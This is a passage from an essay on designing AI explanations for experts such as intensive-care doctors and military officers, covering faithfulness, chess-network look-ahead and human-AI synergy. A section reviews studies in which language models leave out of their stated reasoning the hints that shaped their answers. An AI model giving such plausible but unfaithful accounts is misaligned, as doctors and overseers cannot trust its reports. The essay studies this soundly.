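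Recommendations made people more like Ben. Compared with no help, a recommendation alone lowered people's thresholds by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered them by 0.34. Evidence alone did not change them significantly. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but their thresholds were no different from other people's.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the decision. People without help had an estimated threshold of 1.16, far above the neutral value of 0, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The recommendations moved others closer to neutral. A higher threshold for seeing a threat might have kept the *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, while the sailors on the *Stark* might have been saved by a lower one. An officer or a doctor should at least know that a recommendation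 can move their threshold without changing their accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the shift.

None of these three experiments used experts, and all three asked participants to judge facts rather than choose a course of action. Clinicians did take part in a Norwegian study of a program that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 months spent following the program's developers, who had struggled to explain its inner workings in a way that satisfied the clinicians. The clinicians came to trust the program because of a simple graph of the prediction, which they could examine and compare with their own assessment. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further care, so the study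 shows what made them willing to trust the program but not whether it would have improved their decisions.

### Why this and not that

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. A doctor who sees "norepinephrine, no more fluid" probably wants to know why the system didn't recommend another half-litre of fluid, rather than why it didn't recommend surgery. Which reasons are relevant depends on the rival option. The patient's fever is a reason to treat the infection, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between norepinephrine and fluid.

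Miller objects that such explanations usually work as persuasion, because they give the case for the recommended option and the case against its rival. A fairer comparison has four entries:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine, no more fluid | Raises the pressure without adding fluid to the lungs | The heart has to pump against more resistance |
| Another half-litre, then reassess | Helps if the patient is still short of fluid | The last half-litre barely raised the pressure, and the need for oxygen rose |

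A one-sided explanation would leave out the top right and bottom left entries, the ones that would help a doctor notice that the system was wrong.

The system also has to guess which rival option the expert has in mind, which is often the usual treatment. For *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues showed designs for an antidepressant adviser to 14 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians, whose appointments last about 20 minutes, did not want to decide at every visit whether to trust the program. Jacobs and colleagues recommend explanations that appear on request and compare the AI's advice with the current standard of care. For the sepsis advice, that standard is the guideline's suggested volume of early fluid, so the explanation should state why this patient might be an exception.

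### Doctors who accept half of the advice

Experts also split a recommendation into parts and make comparisons that its designers didn't plan. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat sepsis patients from real records with the help of the AI Clinician. The program chooses among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, so it has 25 possible recommendations.

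The researchers saw four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice in every decision, and others relied on some part of it every time. A third group considered each recommendation as a whole and either deferred to it or overrode it. The rest negotiated, deciding which parts of a recommendation mattered most, then following some parts and rejecting, adjusting or delaying others. With the invented patient, a clinician who negotiated might start norepinephrine at once but give another 250 millilitres of fluid before stopping.

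Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and led them to see the AI as more useful, but didn't seem to change how often they agreed with it. However, counting agreement misses much of what doctors do when they negotiate with a recommendation. An explanation could influence the dose or timing they choose without leading them to fully accept or reject the AI's advice.

Negotiation makes sense when one half of the advice is stronger than the other, as it is here, but it carries a risk because the halves may depend on each other. The program estimated the value of a specific dose of norepinephrine combined with a specific amount of fluid, so changing the fluid creates a combination with a different estimate. Evidence for and against each part would help the doctor choose what to change, and a warning could show where the parts depend on each other. The system could also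 recalculate the forecast for the doctor's version, which is the kind of help Prudence offers.

### The cost in time, and experts who don't compare

Reading evidence instead of a recommendation took people about 20 seconds longer in Benk and Miller's experiment and 15 seconds longer in Kornowicz's. A doctor with a few minutes has time for that. At 20 extra seconds per contact, a crew assessing 30 contacts would need ten more minutes, which is far too long during an attack. Miller accepts that evaluative AI takes more effort, and proposes it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. An air campaign fits that description well, but septic shock fits it less well because the doctor has to act soon.

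Showing evidence only on request saves time, but the people who most need it may not ask. An officer who is certain that an aircraft is hostile has no reason to open a list of evidence against it. Miller suggests, as one option, that the system show nothing while the expert decides, and step in only if it disagrees strongly. An expert would then spend time on the evidence in perhaps one case in ten. But stepping in may not be enough to change the mind of an expert who has already decided. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

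A deeper objection is that experts seldom compare options, so a table of rival actions seems to push them back to the slow procedure that the fire officers didn't use. Hutchins and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to expect experienced people to weigh the pros and cons of several options when they must decide quickly.

But their story-building display compared explanations of what was happening, and experts do weigh such explanations when the evidence conflicts, as the cruiser commander in the Persian Gulf did. For the invented patient, the useful comparison is likewise between fluid in the lungs and worsening pneumonia. Most doctors who knew which of these the patient had would not need a table of treatments.

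The objection is also weaker for decisions that involve several parties, because the forest-fire commanders compared options most often in those decisions. A headquarters planning a campaign with allies can therefore use a full comparison table. A doctor at the bedside already has one action in mind and may need only the strongest evidence against it.

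## Whether an explanation is true of the model

A doctor who reads a short, sensible reason beside the recommendation "norepinephrine, no more fluid" will probably assume that the program used that reason. This assumption can be false even when the reason is medically sound.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They add that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be correct or incorrect about the world, for example about a patient's heart and lungs.

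Suppose the invented sepsis system learned from the records of a hospital where doctors usually stopped fluid after 2 litres. It therefore advises against more fluid for almost anyone who has had that much. A separate language model then writes the explanation, "The heart is not coping with the fluid", and an ultrasound scan confirms it. The explanation is plausible and correct, but it isn't faithful, because the system would have given the same advice to a patient with a strong heart.

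The next patient might be a 30-year-old who is dehydrated after days of vomiting, has had 2 litres of fluid and needs a third. The system again advises against more fluid, and the language model gives another medical reason. A doctor who believes the system takes the heart into account is more likely to follow this advice.

Explanations built from cues, expectancies and causal stories are more likely than most to persuade experts even when they are not true of the model, because they suit the way experts think. By contrast, a heat map that highlights an empty corner of an X-ray looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in that situation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024)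 argues that the usual training of language models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones.

A convincing explanation isn't more likely to be unfaithful to the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and faithfulness scores tended to rise together, although the sample was small and a language model scored the plausibility. Even so, an expert can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by how good it sounds.

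### Changing a cue or removing a reason

The most direct check is to change something the explanation mentions and run the system again. For example, two sepsis systems might both advise against more fluid for the invented patient and give the same three reasons: the history of heart failure, the poor response to the last half-litre, and the rising need for oxygen. Each system gives this advice when its probability for that option is above 0.50.

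| Change to the patient's record | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| No history of heart failure | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Pressure rose well after the last half-litre | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Need for oxygen steady | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All three changes together | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 litre of fluid given, not 2 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

System A's explanation is unfaithful, because the system keeps its advice even when all three reasons are gone and drops it when the volume of fluid changes, which the explanation doesn't mention. System B does depend on the three reasons, but any two are enough to keep it above 0.50. A tester who changed one reason at a time would see no change of advice in either system and might conclude that both explanations were false.

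A program could make these six runs before the doctor saw anything. But the altered records have to describe patients who could exist, because a chart that shows four half-litre doses and a total of 1 litre may produce odd behaviour in any model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on clinical uses of language models, adds that a model can be good at explaining its present answer but bad at identifying what would change it, so a hospital should test the two separately.

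The reverse check removes information from the input that the explanation doesn't mention. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does this with hints planted in questions. If the model's explanation doesn't credit the hint, the method deletes the hint and has the model answer again, so the final answer can't depend on it. Hiding the fluid volume from System A in the same way would probably overturn its advice.

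### Scoring forecasts and comparing sequences

Expectancies need a different check, in which a hospital compares them with what happened. If a system gives each of 200 patients an 80% chance of reaching 65 mmHg within 30 minutes, about 160 should get there. If only 120 do, its forecasts are too optimistic. The comparison works only for patients whose doctors followed the advice, since the others received a different treatment.

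Accurate forecasts don't show that an explanation is faithful. A hospital could attach an excellent forecasting program to System A, and the system's advice would still depend on the 2 litres. If a program chooses by its own predictions, as Lin and colleagues' does, a tester can alter a prediction and see whether the choice changes.

A displayed sequence of moves can be compared with the search that produced the recommendation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search. The search visits a move more often if the network favours it or if the positions that follow look good, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 visits went through the recommended move, with 6,000 of them continuing with one reply and 50 with another. A line that shows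 the second reply may be legal and easy to follow, but it contributed almost nothing to the choice.

A learned treatment policy usually doesn't run a search when it recommends a treatment. In that case, an animation of the patient's next six hours doesn't correspond to anything the policy computed, unless the network works out future steps internally while producing its recommendation.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

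Chess offers a way to test whether a network looks ahead. Leela's network plays strongly even with the search switched off, when it chooses a move from the current position alone. It might do this by recognising patterns or by representing future moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They made a slightly altered board for each puzzle, then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered board into its calculation for the original one. This made little difference for most squares, but a large difference for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one layer of the network, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50%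 to 13%.

They also found a connection that carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Blocking a single entry in it, out of about 1.5 million such entries, had a similar effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program trained on the network's internal values predicted the player's following move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

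This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play in hard puzzles that the network had solved. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the evidence to information up to seven moves ahead and to several alternative lines, and found that the behaviour varied greatly from one position to another. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found internal plans in a program that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and showed that interfering with those plans affected what the program did.

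The most important result for explanations comes from Sandmann and colleagues' study of puzzles that the same network gets wrong. In many of them, the winning move was the network's first choice partway through the calculation, but the final layers replaced it with a quieter move. The look-ahead had worked normally, and the later layers favoured safe moves. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An explanation based on the winning line would have described a real calculation inside the network but been wrong about why it played the move it did.

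Research on language models shows a similar gap. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters met this standard when it wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming. In rhyming couplets, even large models seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break in the largest models of three families. Swapping those values changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the others, so those models contained the information but didn't use it at that point.

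Rhymes and chess puzzles are very different from a plan for an air campaign. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a known right answer, and a headquarters may have neither.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

Language models can also write out their reasoning in the kind of prose an expert would like to read. Many produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the answer. To test whether these steps are faithful to how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

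In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that influence them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so an explanation's length and detail don't show that it is faithful.

Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. This gap matters because a busy doctor is likely to read only the final answer. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer also has less room for it.

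*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt included a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. The hints were blunt ("The correct answer is option B"), and a model trained to follow instructions might well follow them. Hospital charts contain subtler hints, such as a junior doctor's note that suggests heart failure. If a system takes its conclusion from that note but explains it only in terms of physiology, the consultant will mistake the advice for a second opinion.

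Afolabi and colleagues also deleted the parts of the question that each reasoning step relied on, one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small models with 150 questions. In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini listed five factors behind its answer. Three of the five changed the answer when removed, for a score of 0.60. The average score over all the questions was 0.233.

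These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing just one then doesn't change the answer, as with System B. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps misses such combinations. Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones, at 0.212 against 0.398, which surprised Bolla and colleagues. A model with low confidence in its answer may change it after any deletion, or even when given the same question twice, which would raise its score without making its stated reasons any truer.

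Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a more useful approach for decision makers. They asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.30. Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The similar cases came from real data on subjects such as heart disease and could differ in two features at once.

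So the explanations did contain information about how the models decide. They also helped observers predict a model's decisions better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is a reason not to have one program choose the treatment and another write the reasons. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. The observers were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much a doctor would learn from the explanations.

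Written steps seem to be most faithful when the model needs them to reach its answer. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, then replaced one written step with a wrong arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the error through to the answer 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time. None of the models tested could reliably handle four or more swaps without writing them down. A long supply calculation may resemble this task, but a textbook case of pneumonia probably doesn't, because a model can recognise it at once and write the reasons afterwards. Even a model that depends on all its written steps can leave out what led it to take them.

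All these tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. So a hospital would have to test its own system on the kinds of patients it treats.

### Whether a checkable justification is enough

Some would say that an unfaithful explanation is worthless to a decision maker, or worse. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that it may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale when it doesn't. Others would say that a doctor has to treat the patient, not understand the model, and that a reason the doctor can check is good enough wherever it came from.

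The second view is clearly right in some cases. If a chess engine reports checkmate in three, a player can confirm it by checking every reply, so it doesn't matter how the engine found the mate. Nisbett and Wilson showed that people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable too, but colleagues still find these accounts useful because they can check them against the facts.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about the program's reasoning, but users do better with them because they can recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation. Jacovi and Goldberg use this example to warn against treating users' success as proof that an explanation is faithful. It also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful.

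However, few strategic recommendations can be verified as completely as a checkmate. The scan can confirm that the heart is weak, but not that another half-litre would do more harm than good. The doctor relies on the system for that judgment, so it matters what the system's advice depends on. System A gives the same advice for weak hearts and strong ones, so its agreement with the scan is no evidence about the heart. A doctor who treats that agreement as further confirmation is counting the scan's evidence twice.

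A one-sided justification can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. An easy test is to ask the program that wrote it to argue instead for another half-litre of fluid, using the same patient record. If the second argument is just as convincing, the first gave the doctor little evidence about which treatment is better.

The claim that unfaithful explanations are worthless goes too far, then, but a checkable reason is enough only for the part of the advice that the doctor can actually check. Much of the harm comes from presenting a justification as an account of how the system reached its advice. An honest display for System A would keep the two apart:

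> This advice depends mainly on the 2 litres already given. The system did not rely on the state of the heart. Separately, the rising need for oxygen suggests that the heart is not coping, which an ultrasound scan could confirm.

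## Does matching explanations to expert reasoning improve decisions?

An explanation can be true of the model and correct about the patient and still not help the doctor decide. The case for explanations that match expert reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Experts decide mostly by recognising a situation and mentally simulating an action.
2. An explanation helps an expert only if it supplies something that this process uses.
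3. Cues, expectancies and simulations supply it, and feature attributions mostly don't.
4. Supplying it improves decisions.

According to this argument, an explanation can help an expert only if it supports recognition or simulation, so a risk score or a set of Shapley values that supports neither can't help. Designers need this claim to justify leaving other information out of a display, but not to justify adding cues. A single explanation that helps an expert in some other way would refute it.

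The field studies support the premise about recognition well for experienced people with little time, but less well for planning staffs. Little direct evidence came from intensive care until a 2026 study, which is also relevant to the other premises.

### Eight kinds of information about a septic patient

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* uses "cue" for any piece of information from an AI, not just for an observable sign. Two of its researchers joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds at four hospitals, then interviewed some of the clinicians. In a separate part of the study, 25 physicians thought aloud in video calls while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from real records. These physicians were fellows, who have completed residency and are just starting to make treatment decisions on their own.

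The researchers chose difficult cases. One scenario they searched for closely resembles the invented patient, with borderline blood pressure, a history of heart failure and a lot of recent fluid.

A single program supplied all the information by finding the 100 past patients most similar to the one on the screen and summarising their condition, treatment and outcomes. The researchers combined eight kinds of information into seven displays. Each physician decided three cases, each with a different display, and one case without AI.

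| Information shown | How physicians used it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | No observed influence |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at conflicting signs |
| Risk of death or of needing vasopressors | Felt surer of a plan if the risk was clearly high or low; gathered more information if it was moderate |
| Difference in risk between plans | Chose between plans, or felt free to choose if the risks were similar |
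| How often other clinicians chose a plan | Felt surer of common plans and doubted rare ones |
| Whether most clinicians agreed on a plan | Often followed a consensus; felt free to choose if there was none |
| Mention of a plan | Considered it |
| Recommended plan | Accepted, adapted or rejected it |

The physicians mostly worked as the recognition-primed decision model predicts. They usually formed a first assessment automatically while reading the data, and they rarely considered several workable treatments. When unsure, they often proposed giving a little fluid and watching what happened. A clinician on one of the rounds said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." This practice also suggests that expectancies would suit these doctors, since they already use the patient's response to test their assessment.

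### An option the physician had not considered

One of the four patients was a man in his seventies who had spent 52 hours in intensive care. He was on more than one vasopressor and needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because of too much fluid. Every display for this patient mentioned diuretics, which make the kidneys remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and 9 of those 12 decided to give them. Of the 6 physicians without AI, only one considered them.

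The groups are small, and if the displays had made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the physicians' comments support the result. One said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about [diuretics]" unless the patient's breathing had got worse.

Merely mentioning a plan could prompt physicians to consider it, regardless of the information that came with it. This is a problem for the premise that explanations help only by supplying something recognition uses, because the mention supplied an option that the physicians' own recognition mostly hadn't produced, rather than a sign to look for, a forecast or a simulation.

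In the premise's defense, the physicians still had to judge the option by recognition. The physician who hadn't thought of diuretics then mentioned the patient's excess fluid and worsening breathing, and concluded that diuretics were reasonable. But if an unexplained option is enough to prompt this reasoning, an experienced doctor may sometimes need only the recommendation.

It is also unclear whether the nine physicians were right. The doctors who originally treated this patient gave no fluid and continued the vasopressors. The study measured how information influenced reasoning, not what happened to patients.

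### Explanations that interrupt recognition

Another patient, a woman in her sixties, had a history of heart-valve disease, which one display flagged as unusual among similar patients. This history would normally be a reason to give less fluid, but a recent heart ultrasound had shown no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

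The flag seemed like a reason not to give fluid, yet it led physicians to give more because it drew their attention to a contradiction and made them resolve it. Otherwise, they might have settled for a cautious dose without asking whether the heart disease was still present.

Some clinicians on the rounds wanted this kind of interruption. One wanted a tool to "short-circuit" mental shortcuts and prompt the doctor to take a step back.

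Surprising advice can also prompt experts to form a new explanation of a case. For one patient, a display showed that similar patients did best when doctors stopped both fluid and vasopressors. The physician was confused at first, then reasoned that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on ventilators, could be lowering the blood pressure. The display had supplied no part of this explanation. The physician decided to give some fluid anyway, then stop treatment if the patient seemed to be recovering.

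But surprise can also lead doctors to talk themselves into bad advice. Several physicians thought of new reasons for a recommendation that had seemed odd to them, then followed it. Koehler's review suggests that inventing these reasons would also have made them more confident in the advice. A physician who invents a justification for the AI's plan may mistake that justification for independent support for the plan.

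Explanations can also help people tell others why a decision was made. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who worked with AI systems, six of them physicians. The physicians made the final decision and needed explanations that let them verify the system's output. Bankers needed explanations because software had approved or refused a loan and they had to tell the customer why. A commander who has to defend a plan to allies may need explanations both to check the plan and to justify it.

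The premise is therefore too strong. An explanation can help the expert recognize the situation, but it can also add an option or make the expert stop and reassess. If the premise were broadened to count all of these as things the expert's process uses, it would be true of anything that ever changed an expert's mind, including a saliency map, and would no longer help a designer choose between explanations.

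### Typical features and unusual features

The sepsis study offers an unusually close comparison for testing the premise that cues help and attributions mostly don't. Its lists of typical and unusual features came from the same records and the same 100 similar patients, and appeared together on one display. Physicians visibly used the unusual features but not the typical ones.

This may help explain why the AI Clinician's explanations, which also listed what was typical about a patient, had no effect on average. An experienced doctor who has recognised septic shock already expects low blood pressure, so a list that confirms it adds nothing. An unexpected finding may mean that the doctor has misread the situation.

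Typical features may still influence some people. Only ten to twelve of the decisions involved this display, and thinking aloud reveals only the influences people mention. A physician who glanced at the typical features and felt reassured might not have said so.

The comparison also blurs the distinction between cues and attributions. Both lists contained patient features, and neither explained what the features meant together. The unusual features worked more like cues because they stood out against what was normal for such a patient. A designer might therefore improve an ordinary attribution display by showing only the inputs that are both influential and unexpected.

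*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* uses a similar idea to reconcile two earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues found that people made better decisions when the AI explained itself with examples than when it listed features. Prinster and colleagues found that features worked better for diagnosing chest X-rays. But the two experiments used the same names for different information. Chen's feature display gave every feature equal prominence, while Prinster's highlighted one region of the X-ray. Chen's examples showed several past cases and whether the AI had been right about them, while Prinster's showed a single similar image.

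This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. The researchers suggest removing one piece of information at a time from the same display. This would give better evidence about cues than another comparison of "attributions" and "examples", because each label covers both useful and useless displays.

### When the help arrives

The physicians generally wanted to see unusual features after they had formed their own impression. One said, "I still want to look through first myself." Another would treat a patient with an odd heart rate in the usual way, and think harder about the heart rate only if the patient didn't improve. On this view, the best time to interrupt an expert is when something they expected hasn't happened.

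Doctors' preferred timing may not always lead to the best decisions. Forming an opinion first can make experts less willing to accept good advice, as in the radiology studies that Le and colleagues cited. But if doctors see the advice first, they may never form an independent opinion. The sepsis study can't settle the question, because its physicians could look at the AI's information whenever they liked.

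Miller's idea that the system should step in only when it disagrees suggests a compromise in which it shows only the evidence that conflicts with the doctor's assessment. If a doctor proposed another half-litre of fluid for the invented patient, the system would show that the patient needed more oxygen after the last half-litre. If the doctor proposed norepinephrine, it would show nothing, or perhaps the clear X-ray from six hours ago. Researchers could test this by randomly varying when the information appears while keeping its content the same.

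What doctors wanted also conflicted with what seemed to influence them. One physician wanted the system to predict which treatments reasonable doctors would consider and delete the rest. That would save time, but most of the physicians' first ideas for the man in his seventies didn't include diuretics, so a system that predicted those ideas would have deleted diuretics for them.

How much clinicians wanted an AI's help depended on the kind of decision as well as the moment. They said guidelines largely settle the first steps, such as starting antibiotics and fluid at the first suspicion of sepsis. For these steps, they wanted an AI only to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They were more interested in help with decisions on which good doctors disagree, such as how much fluid to give in total or which treatment to withdraw first as a patient recovers. But several cases the researchers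 had chosen for their difficulty seemed routine to the physicians, who were then less open to help.

### How much expertise the user has

The 25 fellows knew far more than the members of the public who take part in most experiments on explanations, but less than the senior doctors who supervise them. A consultant with 20 years' experience might have thought of diuretics without a prompt, but might also be harder to interrupt. Several senior clinicians on the rounds described firm personal approaches to fluid that they knew their colleagues didn't share. In the insulin study, too, it was mainly the less experienced clinicians who benefited.

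An explanation that helps fellows may therefore not help consultants. Fellows may benefit from hearing which cues matter, but consultants already know most of them and may benefit more from hearing about an exception or an option they have stopped considering.

Professional training may also change how people use unexplained advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers could therefore see when people wrongly followed the algorithm and when they wrongly ignored it.

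The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the algorithm's reliability. Their courses on AI and military decision making could be the cause, but so could the traits of people who attend West Point or volunteer for a survey (45% of the invited cadets completed this one). Cadets are also not yet officers, let alone experienced commanders. Still, the study suggests that teaching people about a system beforehand could achieve some of what designers expect from explanations at the moment of decision.

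### Liking an explanation, trusting a system and deciding well

The premise that matching explanations improve decisions needs evidence about decisions. Much of the research measures something easier.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) asked members of the public to rate six kinds of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan or making a diagnosis. Some compared the person with somebody who got the opposite result, some described what the person would have to change, and one listed every cause. Researchers often recommend contrastive explanations because they seem natural to people, but these weren't the most popular or the easiest to understand overall. Ratings depended on the situation and the person. The ratings are useful for designing a bank's letters to customers, but they don't show which explanations improve decisions, because people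 can like an explanation that leads them to the wrong conclusion.

Studies of trust have a similar limit. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine attributes, including precision, human control, civilian casualties and regulation.

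On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian casualties. None of the nine attributes was an explanation, so we can't tell from the survey how much explanations would add. But the link between trust and performance suggests that an officer who asks "why should I trust this?" may want a test record more than an account of the current case. The survey measured only stated trust, and officers might act differently under pressure.

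*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to an actual decision by testing participants with a replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

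This study found no sign that soldiers simply approved whatever a machine suggested, although many legal scholars had assumed they would. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

The abstract also reports that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, which would be a benefit. But a smaller gap between how officers treat human and machine advice is an improvement only if the two deserve equal trust. If the AI's targets were less reliable, the officers' reluctance would have been sensible, and detailed information that removed it could lead to more wrongful strikes. An experiment needs both good and bad recommendations to measure whether officers rely on the AI appropriately.

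### Better than the doctor, or better than both

Researchers judge decisions that people make with an AI by two standards. The easier standard is that the person does better with the AI than alone. The harder one, often called synergy, is that the two together do better than either does alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an overview, similarly concludes that AI usually helps people do better than they do alone, but that studies rarely find synergy.

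Synergy is hard to achieve because an expert who corrects some of an AI's errors may also overrule some of its good advice. Suppose an AI gives the right advice in 70 of 100 cases, and an expert catches and corrects half of its 30 errors. This adds 15 correct decisions, so the pair beats the AI alone only if the expert wrongly overrules fewer than 15 of the 70 good recommendations, or about 21%. If the AI is right in 90 cases, catching half of its errors adds only 5 correct decisions, and the expert must wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of the 90 good recommendations, or under 6%.

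As an AI improves, experts have to be more selective about when they disagree with it. An explanation can help by exposing the AI's errors or by stopping experts from rejecting good advice. An explanation that only increases trust in the AI makes experts less likely to reject good advice but also less likely to catch errors.

Synergy is the wrong standard for some purposes. If a hospital requires a doctor to make the final decision, the relevant comparison is between the doctor's performance with and without the explanation, even if the program alone would do better still. Trials of attributions found modest results at best on this comparison, but they don't show that cues or expectancies would fail too.

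The TADMUS experiment is the closest to a direct test with experts, but it couldn't show which displays caused the improvement. The premise that experts make better decisions when explanations match their reasoning is therefore plausible but largely untested.

### Explanations with feedback

The older experiments may have had disappointing results partly because participants had little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most of them limited learning, for example by never telling people whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that gave this feedback and with negative synergy in studies that didn't.

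The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not have caused the difference, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary it directly. But the result makes sense given that Klein and Kahneman agreed that experts need reliable feedback to learn from situations. Experts presumably also need feedback to learn which explanations tend to accompany bad advice, since without it a doctor can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

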